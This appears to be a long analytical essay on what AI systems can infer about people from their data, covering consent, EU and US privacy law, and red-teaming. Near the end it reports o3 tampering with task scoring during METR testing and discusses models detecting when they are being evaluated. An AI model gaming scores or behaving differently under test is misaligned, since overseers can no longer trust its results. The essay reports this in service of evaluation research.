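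Todd reaches a milder conclusion about the heads of AI companies. He found that they were only slightly too optimistic. The things they predicted for the next six months took six to 18 months.

Productivity is harder to score, because people who find AI useful may not know how much time it saves. In Anthropic's interviews, 86% of participants from the general workforce said AI saved them time, but nobody timed their work. Anthropic warns that such accounts may not match practice. Among the same participants, 65% described AI's main role as working alongside them, yet an analysis of Claude conversations classed only 47% of tasks that way. The samples were different, so the gap doesn't prove the participants were mistaken.

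Specialists have corrected their estimates too. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considers AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI for coding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously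 given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The November revision relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8), which would put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and the same calculation with 1.3 gives only about 1.2. If METR is right, forecasters who overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 underestimated it in 2026. The prediction for 2027 can't be scored yet.

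### From test scores to a single comment

The forecasts concern how good the best system will be by some date, while judging an inference means deciding whether a particular clue is enough for an existing system. A forecaster can be years off about mathematics tests and still recognize that a system can infer Melbourne from the phrase "hook turn". Two people who agree entirely about the pace of AI could also disagree about what a system could infer from a joke about laundry.

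Accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another either. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. If skill at predicting technology doesn't transfer to predicting politics, we shouldn't assume that it transfers to reading clues about strangers.

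Forecasting errors do matter when someone has to judge how long a text will stay anonymous. An expert who expects slow progress may publish a transcript that next year's models can match to a name. New material on the web can also make a text easier to identify. Li points out that some of the scientists' papers were unpublished when Anthropic released the interviews, and a search agent can find each one once it appears. The seventh interview could become identifiable this way even if the model doesn't improve.

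Whether experts are better at judging the clues themselves is still unknown. Researchers could easily find out by giving Wang and colleagues' 32 comments to people who test AI systems or approve data releases, and counting both misses and false alarms.

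## Asking for consent when people cannot foresee the inferences

Companies often justify using personal data by pointing out that people agreed to it. In medicine and research, consent is usually considered valid if the person has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and agrees to a specific purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It makes companies ask in clear and plain language, but it doesn't make them check that anyone understood. Someone can therefore give legally valid consent and still be badly mistaken about what a system will infer.

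### The argument step by step

The case against relying on consent goes like this:

1. A person agrees to share some data, such as their messages to a chatbot.
2. A system can infer something more from the data, which the person doesn't foresee.
3. People consent only to what they foresee.
4. The person therefore hasn't consented to the inference.

Asking for consent assumes that people will make a real decision, but many click "agree" without making one, and an employee whose company requires a chatbot may have no choice.

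The second step is true of some people and some inferences. Wang and colleagues' participants missed about half of the inferable attributes, but they also expected inferences that the dataset counted as impossible. People who use a chatbot believing it can infer everything have foreseen the inference. But if they turn down a useful service because of an inference it can't make, they have also chosen on bad information, though they lose convenience rather than privacy.

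The third step is too strong as it stands. Patients agree to operations without foreseeing every consequence. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must warn of material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. By that standard, users don't have to foresee that "hook turn" points to Melbourne, but they need to know that casual remarks can reveal their location, health or income, and who might use those conclusions.

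The argument still holds if we weaken the third step to the claim that consent fails when someone doesn't foresee a kind of inference that would have affected their decision. Few people in Kröger and colleagues' voice survey were aware that a recording can reveal a speaker's health, and most would probably want to know that before agreeing to let a company keep the recording.

It is hard to say how broad a "kind" should be. A company could warn that it may infer personal characteristics from anything a user shares, which would be true but would not help someone decide whether to mention a symptom. A complete list would be too long to read, and a better model could make it out of date within months.

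People can consent without knowing every risk. Volunteers in a drug trial accept the possibility of undiscovered side effects because the researchers tell them that the risks are partly unknown and that they can leave. To get similar consent to inference, a company would need to say honestly what it doesn't know and give people an effective way to withdraw. Withdrawing is harder here than in a drug trial, since deleting a message doesn't necessarily delete what a system concluded from it.

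A more basic objection is that nobody needs permission to draw a conclusion. A colleague who notices that you have stopped drinking and guesses that you are pregnant hasn't wronged you, but might wrong you by telling your manager. On this view, the inference itself is harmless, and people should be asked only about how it is used. That seems right for a passing guess, but it is less convincing when a company stores its guesses about millions of people, because a stored guess can leak, or a later owner can find a new use for it.

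### What people understand when they agree

In 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School gave a nationally representative sample of more than 2,000 Americans a 17-question quiz about digital marketing. They concluded that Americans can't truly give informed consent to data collection. According to Price, in *Report From Annenberg/UPenn*, 77% got nine or fewer questions right, and more than 80% wrongly believed that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, stops apps from selling users' health data to marketers.

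The quiz mostly tested knowledge of rules and business practices, so someone could fail it and still have a good idea of what their data reveals. But the survey's finding that 56% misunderstood the term "privacy policy" bears directly on consent. They often took it to mean that a company won't share their data without permission, and people who believe this may agree more readily when they see that a company has a policy.

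Chatbot users have similar misunderstandings. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*Hoovered up as a data point*, 2025). About 24% said they had read the privacy policy, which is probably an exaggeration, since an earlier UK study found that fewer than 1% of people clicked on such policies. Sixty-one people knew they could opt out of having their chats used to train models, but only 15 (7% of those surveyed) had done so.

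Many respondents also overestimated what opting out or deleting their chats would do. While 54% understood that opting out affects only future training, 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them. About 43% thought deleting their chats would remove it within days. Malki and colleagues explain that companies have no practical way to remove these learned patterns on request. The survey didn't cover whether people expect a company to delete its conclusions about them along with their chats.

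The researchers then described ten scenarios and asked participants whether each was possible, whether they had heard of it, and how much it concerned them. The last column below combines the top two points of a five-point scale.

| Scenario | Thought it possible | Already aware of it | Highly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 99.1% | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read chats | 91.0% | 39.8% | 25.2% |
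| Advertisers buy insights about a user's health | 91.9% | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions from budgeting chats | 79.6% | 19.9% | 59.2% |

Most people found the inferences about health and money believable when they read about them, but far fewer had thought of them before. This fits the voice survey and suggests that people could learn something new from a short, specific warning. People were also much more concerned about the inference scenarios than about training. But each inference scenario also included a sale to another company, and the credit scenario added damage to the user's credit score, so we can't tell how much people minded the inference itself.

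For *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 chatbot users in the US, recruited partly through social media and personal contacts. They report low awareness of privacy policies, and found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings. They asked whether people read the policies and felt well informed, but did not test what people knew. Someone who admits to feeling uninformed may be closer to valid consent than someone who is confident and wrong, provided they can still refuse. One of Malki and colleagues' participants described the problem this way: "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

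### Whether people mind

Failing to foresee an inference may not matter much if people would have agreed to it anyway. Hypothetical consent isn't the same as consent, but an unforeseen inference seems less serious if the person is happy with it when they find out.

The best evidence for this reply comes from Monteiro and colleagues, whose 18 participants rated 77.2% of 215 inferences from their own ChatGPT histories as accurate. Their average comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated how interested they felt at 4.33 out of 5, how upset at 1.67, and how afraid at 1.72. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal and said the tool revealed patterns they might have missed in the chat logs.

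Although average comfort was high, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman was disturbed by how much she had shared with OpenAI after seeing a conclusion about her perseverance drawn from her chats about caregiving and coursework. Someone who agrees to inference in general also agrees to the inferences they would be least comfortable with, so a high average isn't much reassurance.

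Twenty-two inferences, or about 10%, made people uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advert that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. Another 15 were accurate but unwelcome, including one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. Participants also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

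The results also offer some evidence that foresight matters. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. Telling people in advance might therefore make an inference more acceptable. But only 12 of the intrusive inferences were expected, and they may have been milder than the surprising ones.

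People's comfort depended more on who would use an inference than on anything else the researchers asked about access. The table shows average comfort out of 5, including the categories that people were most and least willing to share.

| Who would use it, and why | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
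| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants with high privacy concerns gave the AI company an average of 3.56. People said they had chosen to deal with this company and got something in return, which wasn't true of advertisers. Some worried that advertisers would exploit a health problem or another weakness. Because every question paired one user with one purpose, the study can't show whether people objected to advertisers themselves or to advertising as a purpose. About half had trouble with the idea of a third-party tool acting for them, so the bottom row is less reliable.

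Participants also often objected when the system inferred something personal from a task. One had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the system inferred that they were interested in acting. They had agreed to get help with an assignment, which is hard to read as consent to being profiled.

The study probably overstates how acceptable people find inference. The participants came from a university pool, social media and personal referrals, and 15 of them used language models every day. Anyone willing to run their whole chat history through a research tool is probably less worried than someone who would refuse. They also looked at the inferences in private, and no advertiser or employer received them. But the software deliberately added sensitive inferences, which should have lowered the average.

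Having 215 ratings also doesn't make up for having only 18 participants. If we treat the participants as a random sample of similar users, the share who would dislike at least one inference could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The study is enough to reject the claim that inference generally horrifies people. It isn't enough for a company to determine what the public would accept by default, and nobody should use it as a substitute for asking.

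### When the data is about someone else

Even fully informed users can consent only for themselves. A man who asks a chatbot how to support his wife through chemotherapy reveals her illness, even though she may never have used the chatbot. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study found inferences drawn from the chats of another person who shared their account.

Other people's data can also expose someone who shares very little. Suppose that 10,000 people with a certain shopping habit disclose whether they have diabetes, and 30% of them have it. If these volunteers are typical, a company can estimate that anyone else with the habit has a 30% chance of having diabetes. If any one volunteer withdrew, that figure would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the "tyranny of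 the minority", because the few who disclose something make it possible to infer the same thing about everyone else.

Refusing can itself be revealing. Suppose that 20% of drivers are high-risk, and an insurer invites everyone to share their driving data. If 90% of the low-risk drivers accept but only 40% of the high-risk ones do, then 60% of those who refuse are high-risk:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

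A careful driver who values privacy now looks three times as risky as before. The insurer hasn't forced anyone to share data, but other people's choices have made refusing expensive. Better explanations won't fix this, because the careful driver may already understand the inference fully.

### How the law treats inferences

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent or another listed exception to use them. For most other personal data, consent is one of six legal grounds. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use the data without asking unless the interests of the people affected outweigh its own. None of the eight attributes in Wang and colleagues' survey is itself a special category, so a company may be able to infer someone's income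 or occupation lawfully without consent.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission would have put much of the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers can often work out someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. Publication would also have revealed something about the partner, who hadn't made the declaration.

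The Court went further in later rulings. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it said the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the medicines are only probably for the customer (C-21/23).

These rulings suit systems that guess, but they have no obvious limit. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, argues that inference makes the line between sensitive and ordinary data unworkable, and that the law should be based on harm and risk instead. If a request for a hotel refrigerator can reveal diabetes, a company that takes the rulings literally might have to treat most messages as health data. In practice, someone at the company has to judge which messages reveal enough to count.

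A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would have avoided this problem by removing the special protection for inferred sensitive facts. The draft, which leaked in November 2025, limited the special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. As Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains, the statement "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gives the example of a courier company that tracks work phones, notices an employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic, and infers a health condition. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on record for decisions about promotions.

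The Commission dropped this change from the version it published on November 19 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*), but kept a plan to narrow the definition of personal data itself. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, data would count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify someone by means it was likely to use. A company could then treat transcripts as anonymous because it had no plausible way to identify the speakers, even if someone else with a search agent could identify them.

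In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject that definition, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). But they welcomed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems incidentally, provided it came with clearer limits and safeguards throughout a system's life.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data but would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The campaign group noyb objects to another part of the text, arguing in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without consent,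 because the law would presume a legitimate interest. The data protection authorities had called a special provision on this unnecessary, since legitimate interest can already justify AI development in some cases. The dispute is largely about whether a company must still show that its own case qualifies.

None of this is law yet, so the Court's broad reading of sensitive data still applies. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the largest political group has paused Parliament's talks.

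California relies more on letting people object afterwards than on asking for their consent first. Its Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, including those it generated itself, but needn't reveal trade secrets about how it generated them. People who didn't foresee an inference can therefore find out about it later.

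But the law has gaps. Its right to deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, so a business can argue that it doesn't have to delete its own conclusions. Californians can also limit the use of their sensitive information, but only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. And if a chatbot acts on a guess mid-conversation without recording it, the business may have nothing to disclose.

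### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that European law focused too much on the data going into a system and too little on the conclusions coming out. They pointed to earlier decisions by the Court of Justice. In 2014, it held that applicants for Dutch residence permits had no right to see the legal analysis of their applications, because the analysis wasn't personal data. In 2017, it held that exam answers and an examiner's comments were personal data, but that a candidate couldn't use the right to correction to change wrong answers.

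Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Before using one for an important decision, an organisation would have to explain:

- why it is acceptable to draw the inference from this data;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose;
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

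The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable inference after it was made. For example, a lender that judged people's reliability from their friends' social media posts would have to justify using those posts and show that they predict repayment.

The proposal is appealing because its protections don't depend on what the person foresaw. It would also protect someone who never shared anything, such as the wife in the chemotherapy example. But critics can fairly ask what "acceptable" means and who decides, since a company making the first assessment has an interest in approving its own product. They can also argue that the GDPR's existing requirements of fairness, accuracy and impact assessment already provide much of the same protection, and that the Court's newer rulings have closed part of the gap the proposal identified.

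Requiring accuracy could make things worse, because the easiest way to make an inference more reliable is often to collect more data. Monteiro and colleagues' participants disliked 15 inferences that were accurate, so the first two questions matter at least as much as the third. The proposal has also become harder to apply since 2019. It suits a lender or insurer that calculates a known score for a known decision, but a general chatbot may draw thousands of different conclusions that nobody listed in advance, and its developer can't justify each one beforehand.

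### Advertising and age prediction

Companies now use chatbot conversations for more than answering questions. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and ads in most regions. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would notify users beforehand, and that it doesn't base ads on conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

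OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the US for people using the free version or its cheapest subscription. It promised not to share conversations with advertisers and to let people turn off personalisation. It also said it wouldn't show ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or to users it knew or predicted to be under 18.

The limits both companies have announced are defined by topic, but a system can infer facts about one topic from a conversation about another. A request for a hotel with a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator is about travel, but it could suggest that the user has diabetes. Users can't tell from a list of topics whether a company excludes inferred health conditions as well as conversations about health, so they can't tell whether a system could use the request to show them ads for diabetes products.

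Advertisers can draw inferences about users without seeing their conversations with a chatbot. If an ad for a law firm appears only when people ask the chatbot about divorce, the firm can guess from a single click that someone asked about divorce, even though that person told only the chatbot.

Consent is an even poorer fit for age prediction. OpenAI's system exists partly to catch teenagers who give an adult's date of birth, and it couldn't do that if they were free to decline. It has to be justified by the protection it gives children, which makes accuracy more important. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users are under 18, and a system flags 90% of them along with 5% of adults. Then 9% of all users are flagged correctly and 4.5% are adults flagged by mistake, so one in three flagged accounts belongs to an adult.

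When the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult must either provide a selfie or identity document, which is more sensitive than the data they had chosen to share, or accept a product designed for teenagers. Their choice to share the extra data is therefore only weakly voluntary. Protecting teenagers may still justify this, but a regulator would need the real error rates to judge.

### What a designer can do

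Designers who can't rely on users to predict a system's inferences could show users some of them. Monteiro and colleagues suggest displaying each new inference next to the messages behind it and letting the user accept or reject it before the system uses it again. Users would then only have to recognise inferences they dislike, which is much easier than predicting them. But the system has to draw an inference before it can show it, and someone else who uses the same account might see it. Few users would review hundreds of inferences, so a preview works best for conclusions the system plans to keep or share.

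A company could also ask for permission to make inferences separately from permission to store messages. The request could name the kind of inference, who will use it and for how long. Someone might let a chatbot remember their interests but not draw conclusions about their marriage, or let it use a health inference only until the end of a conversation. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted such distinctions, and especially wanted to approve any sharing with other companies. But too many requests would train people to click through them. Most people will also keep the default setting, given that only 7% of Malki and colleagues' participants had opted out of training. For agreement to mean anything, sensitive inferences should be off until the user turns them on.

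Some uses of inferences can be ruled out even if the user consents. For example, a company could refuse to use health inferences for advertising or to share inferences about relationships with anyone else. This would protect people who misjudge what a system can infer and people who never used it, but it would also stop some people from getting things they want, such as ads for a treatment they need. Monteiro and colleagues warn that preferences vary so much within each category that banning whole categories would often go too far. A ban is therefore easier to defend for a harmful use than for a type of information. Bans also need auditing, because a model can act on a conclusion without writing it down.

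Finally, a designer can collect less and delete it sooner. A system can't combine 50 messages if it kept only the last five. This reduces the number of clues without requiring anyone to know which ones matter, but a single remark can still reveal a city or a job. It also makes the system less useful. One of Malki and colleagues' participants worked hard not to share personal information and found the answers "too generic". A short retention period works even for someone who has never thought about inference, whereas asking users to remove details relies on the people least able to tell which details are revealing.

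## Testing for inferences the testers did not imagine

A company can rule out harmful uses of an inference only if it knows its system can make that inference. The standard way to find out is red-teaming, which means searching a system for harmful abilities or behaviour, usually before release. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the US military ran simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts an industry group's definition, which begins "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". The structure makes a search repeatable, but it also means people decide beforehand what to look for.

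### From a list of harms to a decision

Red-teamers typically work through five steps:

1. They list the harms that the system might cause.
2. They write probes, which are prompts, images or tasks that should bring out each harm if the system is capable of it.
3. They run the probes, with as many tools, instructions and attempts as they think worthwhile. This is elicitation.
4. They grade what the system produces.
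5. They decide whether to release the system, add safeguards or test further.

Suppose a team is testing a chatbot that accepts photos, and the chatbot can estimate a family's income from a picture of their kitchen. If nobody on the team thinks this is possible, it won't be on their list of inferences to test, and no later step will catch it. If someone lists it but thinks it unlikely, the team may try only a dozen kitchen photos with one plain question. A test that limited could easily miss the ability. When GPT-5-mini was asked to work out where photos were taken, better instructions and web search doubled the share it placed within a kilometre of the right location.

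A developer usually describes its tests in a system card, a report published with a new model. The card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models (OpenAI, 2025) shows how hard testers try when they take an ability seriously. For biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, OpenAI tried several ways to draw out the models' abilities, including using versions of the models trained to comply with unsafe requests. In a simulated cyberattack on an online shop, neither model succeeded alone or with hints, but both succeeded fairly reliably when the testers supplied part of the solution. OpenAI still described its results as a lower bound on what the models could do. It tested inferences about people in photos much less thoroughly, by checking whether the models refused to make them.

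Testers' expectations also affect grading. For example, a search for listed words can miss a reply about carrying insulin. OpenAI asked outside red-teamers to find conversations with images in which a model produced something they considered unsafe. A tester who saw a model correctly name the street in a holiday photo might have been impressed and not reported it.

A large number of probes doesn't fix this. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks, but we can't tell from that number how many kinds of harm the attackers had in mind. Coverage is the share of a system's relevant abilities that a set of tests examines, and some measures of it have the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six preset threat categories a search activates,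 so a search could score six out of six and miss every harm outside those categories.

OpenAI's filter for dangerous biology has a similar problem. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours collecting 309 unsafe conversations, and the filter would have blocked 305 of them, or 98.7%. That figure covers only attacks the red-teamers thought of, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test didn't simulate attackers who change strategy after the filter blocks them.

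### Two teams with the same blind spot

A company might hire two teams and compare their lists of inferences to estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose Team A finds 40 kinds of inference that a system can make and Team B finds 30, with 24 on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. Team A had already found 24 of Team B's 30, or 80%. If Team B's list is a fair sample of everything the system can infer, Team A has found 80% of everything, so the total is:

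estimated total = 40 / 0.8 = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

The teams seem to have found 46 of 50 kinds, or 92%, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the search is nearly finished.

Now suppose that the system can actually make 100 kinds of inference, but both teams can imagine only the same 50. Team A finds each of those 50 with a probability of 80% and Team B with a probability of 60%, independently of each other. We would expect:

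- Team A to find 50 × 0.8 = 40
- Team B to find 50 × 0.6 = 30
- both to find 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24

The figures are identical, but the real coverage is 46%. The formula correctly estimates how many kinds of inference the teams can imagine, but the other 50 cannot be detected from their lists.

A third team improves the estimate only if it can imagine kinds of inference that the first two cannot. Suppose it finds 20 kinds. If it can imagine only the same 50 as the other teams, about 18.4 of its finds will already be on their lists, and the estimate stays at 46 × 20 / 18.4 = 50. If half of what it can imagine lies outside those 50, only about 9.2 of its finds will be on their lists, and the estimate rises to 46 × 20 / 9.2 = 100, which is correct in this example. But the estimate would still be 100 if there were another 50 kinds that none of the three teams could imagine, so it is safer to treat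 any such figure as a minimum.

Matching inferences across two lists is also harder than recognizing marked fish. One team may write "health" where another writes "diabetes" and "depression". If stricter matching cut the overlap from 24 to 20, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60 even though neither team had found anything new. The teams therefore need to agree on what counts as one kind of inference before they start.

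### What developers have reported

Two OpenAI system cards show how a developer's list of inferences to test for can change. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covers the company's first widely available model that could take images as input, and the 2025 card covers o3 and o4-mini. The table compares the two cards' tests of inferences from photos.

| Inference from a photo | GPT-4V, September 2023 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 |
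|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | Tested accuracy and refusals; the model refused more than 98% of requests | Refused 100% of ordinary requests; o3 refused 95% of adversarial ones and o4-mini 88% |
| Traits the photo doesn't support | Tested refusals | Refused 99% (o3) and 95% (o4-mini) of ordinary requests, and 92% and 81% of adversarial ones |
| Gender, race and age | Tested accuracy across demographic groups | No test reported |
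| Where someone took it | Tested on public datasets; the model usually got no closer than the city | No test reported |

The 2023 list is better than one might expect. OpenAI identified location as a privacy risk and measured how well the model could infer it. It said it wasn't too worried because a model that can name only the city is unlikely to reveal someone's precise location by itself.

The refusal tests are harder to interpret, because a high refusal rate shows that a safeguard worked on those requests, not that the model lacks the ability. The second row also covers only inferences that the information supplied doesn't justify, which OpenAI calls ungrounded. One example is asking what job a woman in a photo has. OpenAI has good reason to test for these, since such guesses can spread stereotypes. But an accurate inference from real clues, such as a street sign or the style of a kerb,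 isn't ungrounded, so this test wouldn't count it as a harm.

Privacy also isn't one of the three categories that OpenAI's safety framework tracked for severe harm in 2025. Anthropic's summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly emphasizes cyberattacks and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from such actions to "low" from "very low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Developers can reasonably rank such harms above a guess about someone's income, but the ranking also determines which inferences get strong elicitation.

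### Users find out what o3 can do

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025. By the next afternoon, BGR (2025) was reporting a viral trend in which users had ChatGPT deduce where a photo was taken. The models could zoom in on, crop and rotate a picture to find clues such as shop signs and street markings. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) later wrote that users had "stumbled across" the ability.

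OpenAI's system card for o3 doesn't mention any test of how well the model can locate photos, although the introduction describes models that transform images and search the web while they reason. OpenAI may have run a test and left it out, but users demonstrated the ability before the company reported testing for it.

OpenAI must have imagined the risk, since it had named it in 2023. It may have assumed that models still couldn't identify a location more precisely than the city, or it may have seen the ability as a useful feature. According to PetaPixel, when TechCrunch asked about privacy, OpenAI replied that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in areas like accessibility and research. If OpenAI relied on its old result, repeating the 2023 test would have been enough to check whether it still held.

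The users' experiments were not good measurements. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) used an ordinary photo without obvious landmarks and had to turn off ChatGPT's memory because the model was using details from earlier chats. Two days later, Willison (2025) described a test by Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player. o3 narrowly won on points over five rounds, although Patterson's guess was better in three. One reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photos. The model located one exactly and placed one in the correct country, two in the wrong part of the Mediterranean, and one on the wrong continent.

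People share astonishing successes more readily than dull failures, so the viral examples are weak evidence of how often o3 was right. But one reproducible success is enough to add an inference to the list, and testers can then measure it properly.

### Widening the search

The simplest way to reduce blind spots is to recruit testers with different knowledge. Someone from Melbourne would recognise "hook turn" as a clue, and a nurse might notice what a hotel request reveals about an illness. Recruiting testers from different demographic groups may not be enough, since age, gender and education made no clear difference to how well participants in Wang and colleagues' study predicted inferences.

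The evidence that this works comes mainly from watching real users. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI gave more than a thousand people early access and examined samples of their requests. It looked especially at cases such as inferring people's health from photos, and used what it found to refine its tests. In a separate trial, blind users repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, which led OpenAI to work on describing people without naming them. OpenAI didn't compare these groups with an equal number of its own staff, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the users' backgrounds and how much from having more people.

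Outside researchers can also catch what a developer missed. One matched interviews that Anthropic had published to their participants. Before o3 and o4-mini were released, METR had 15 days to examine early versions and caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. On one task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 runs. METR nevertheless warned that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances.

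Bounties, which pay outsiders for each problem they report, could attract more people than a contract with one organisation. But a bounty that pays only for listed harms is limited to what the company has already thought of. It would need an open category for inferences the company hadn't considered, and a way for researchers to prove them without exposing real people. There seem to be no published results from a bounty of this kind, so its value for finding inferences is unknown.

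Software can try far more ideas than people can. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write test questions for another and found tens of thousands of failures, including replies that leaked private training data. Some of its methods produced varied questions and others difficult ones, and none is guaranteed to find every serious problem. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes testing that started with little knowledge of what failure would look like, but it leaves for future work the cases where testers have no idea at all.

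*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model acts as a scientist and proposes open-ended tasks to probe what a subject model can do. The method found thousands of abilities across several families of models, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated scores. This is good evidence that software can find abilities nobody listed, but weaker evidence that it can find the inferences people are most likely to miss, because the scientist model learned from human writing and may share human blind spots. The scientist and the subject can even be the same model. Neither can confirm a guess about a person, so testers still need people whose true attributes they know.

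Testers can rely less on imagination by listing the types of data and the attributes separately, then testing every combination. Twenty types of data and 30 attributes give 600 combinations, including many that no tester would have thought worth trying. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 30 combinations would look inferable by luck alone, so testers would have to repeat every apparent success on new people. They would still miss any attribute that was not on the list.

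Retesting old data with new models has the clearest support, since a 2026 model did far better than a small 2025 one on Wen and Li's interviews. It also takes fairly little work, because the testers already have the answers. But it finds improvements in known inferences, not new kinds of inference. Developers also have to keep the answers off the web because, as OpenAI warns in its system card for o3, a model with a browser can score highly by looking answers up, without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

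If a developer has a limited budget, I would prioritize retesting, then giving outsiders access, then automating. The developer should retest with each new release, because otherwise people can keep relying on a reassuring result from 2023 long after it stops being true.

### When the model infers that it is being tested

Testers can also underestimate a model's ability to infer that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. The clues can be slight, such as a request that is too tidy or a user who seems to know the answer already. If the model then acts differently, the test no longer shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

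Researchers measure this in three main ways. The most direct is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

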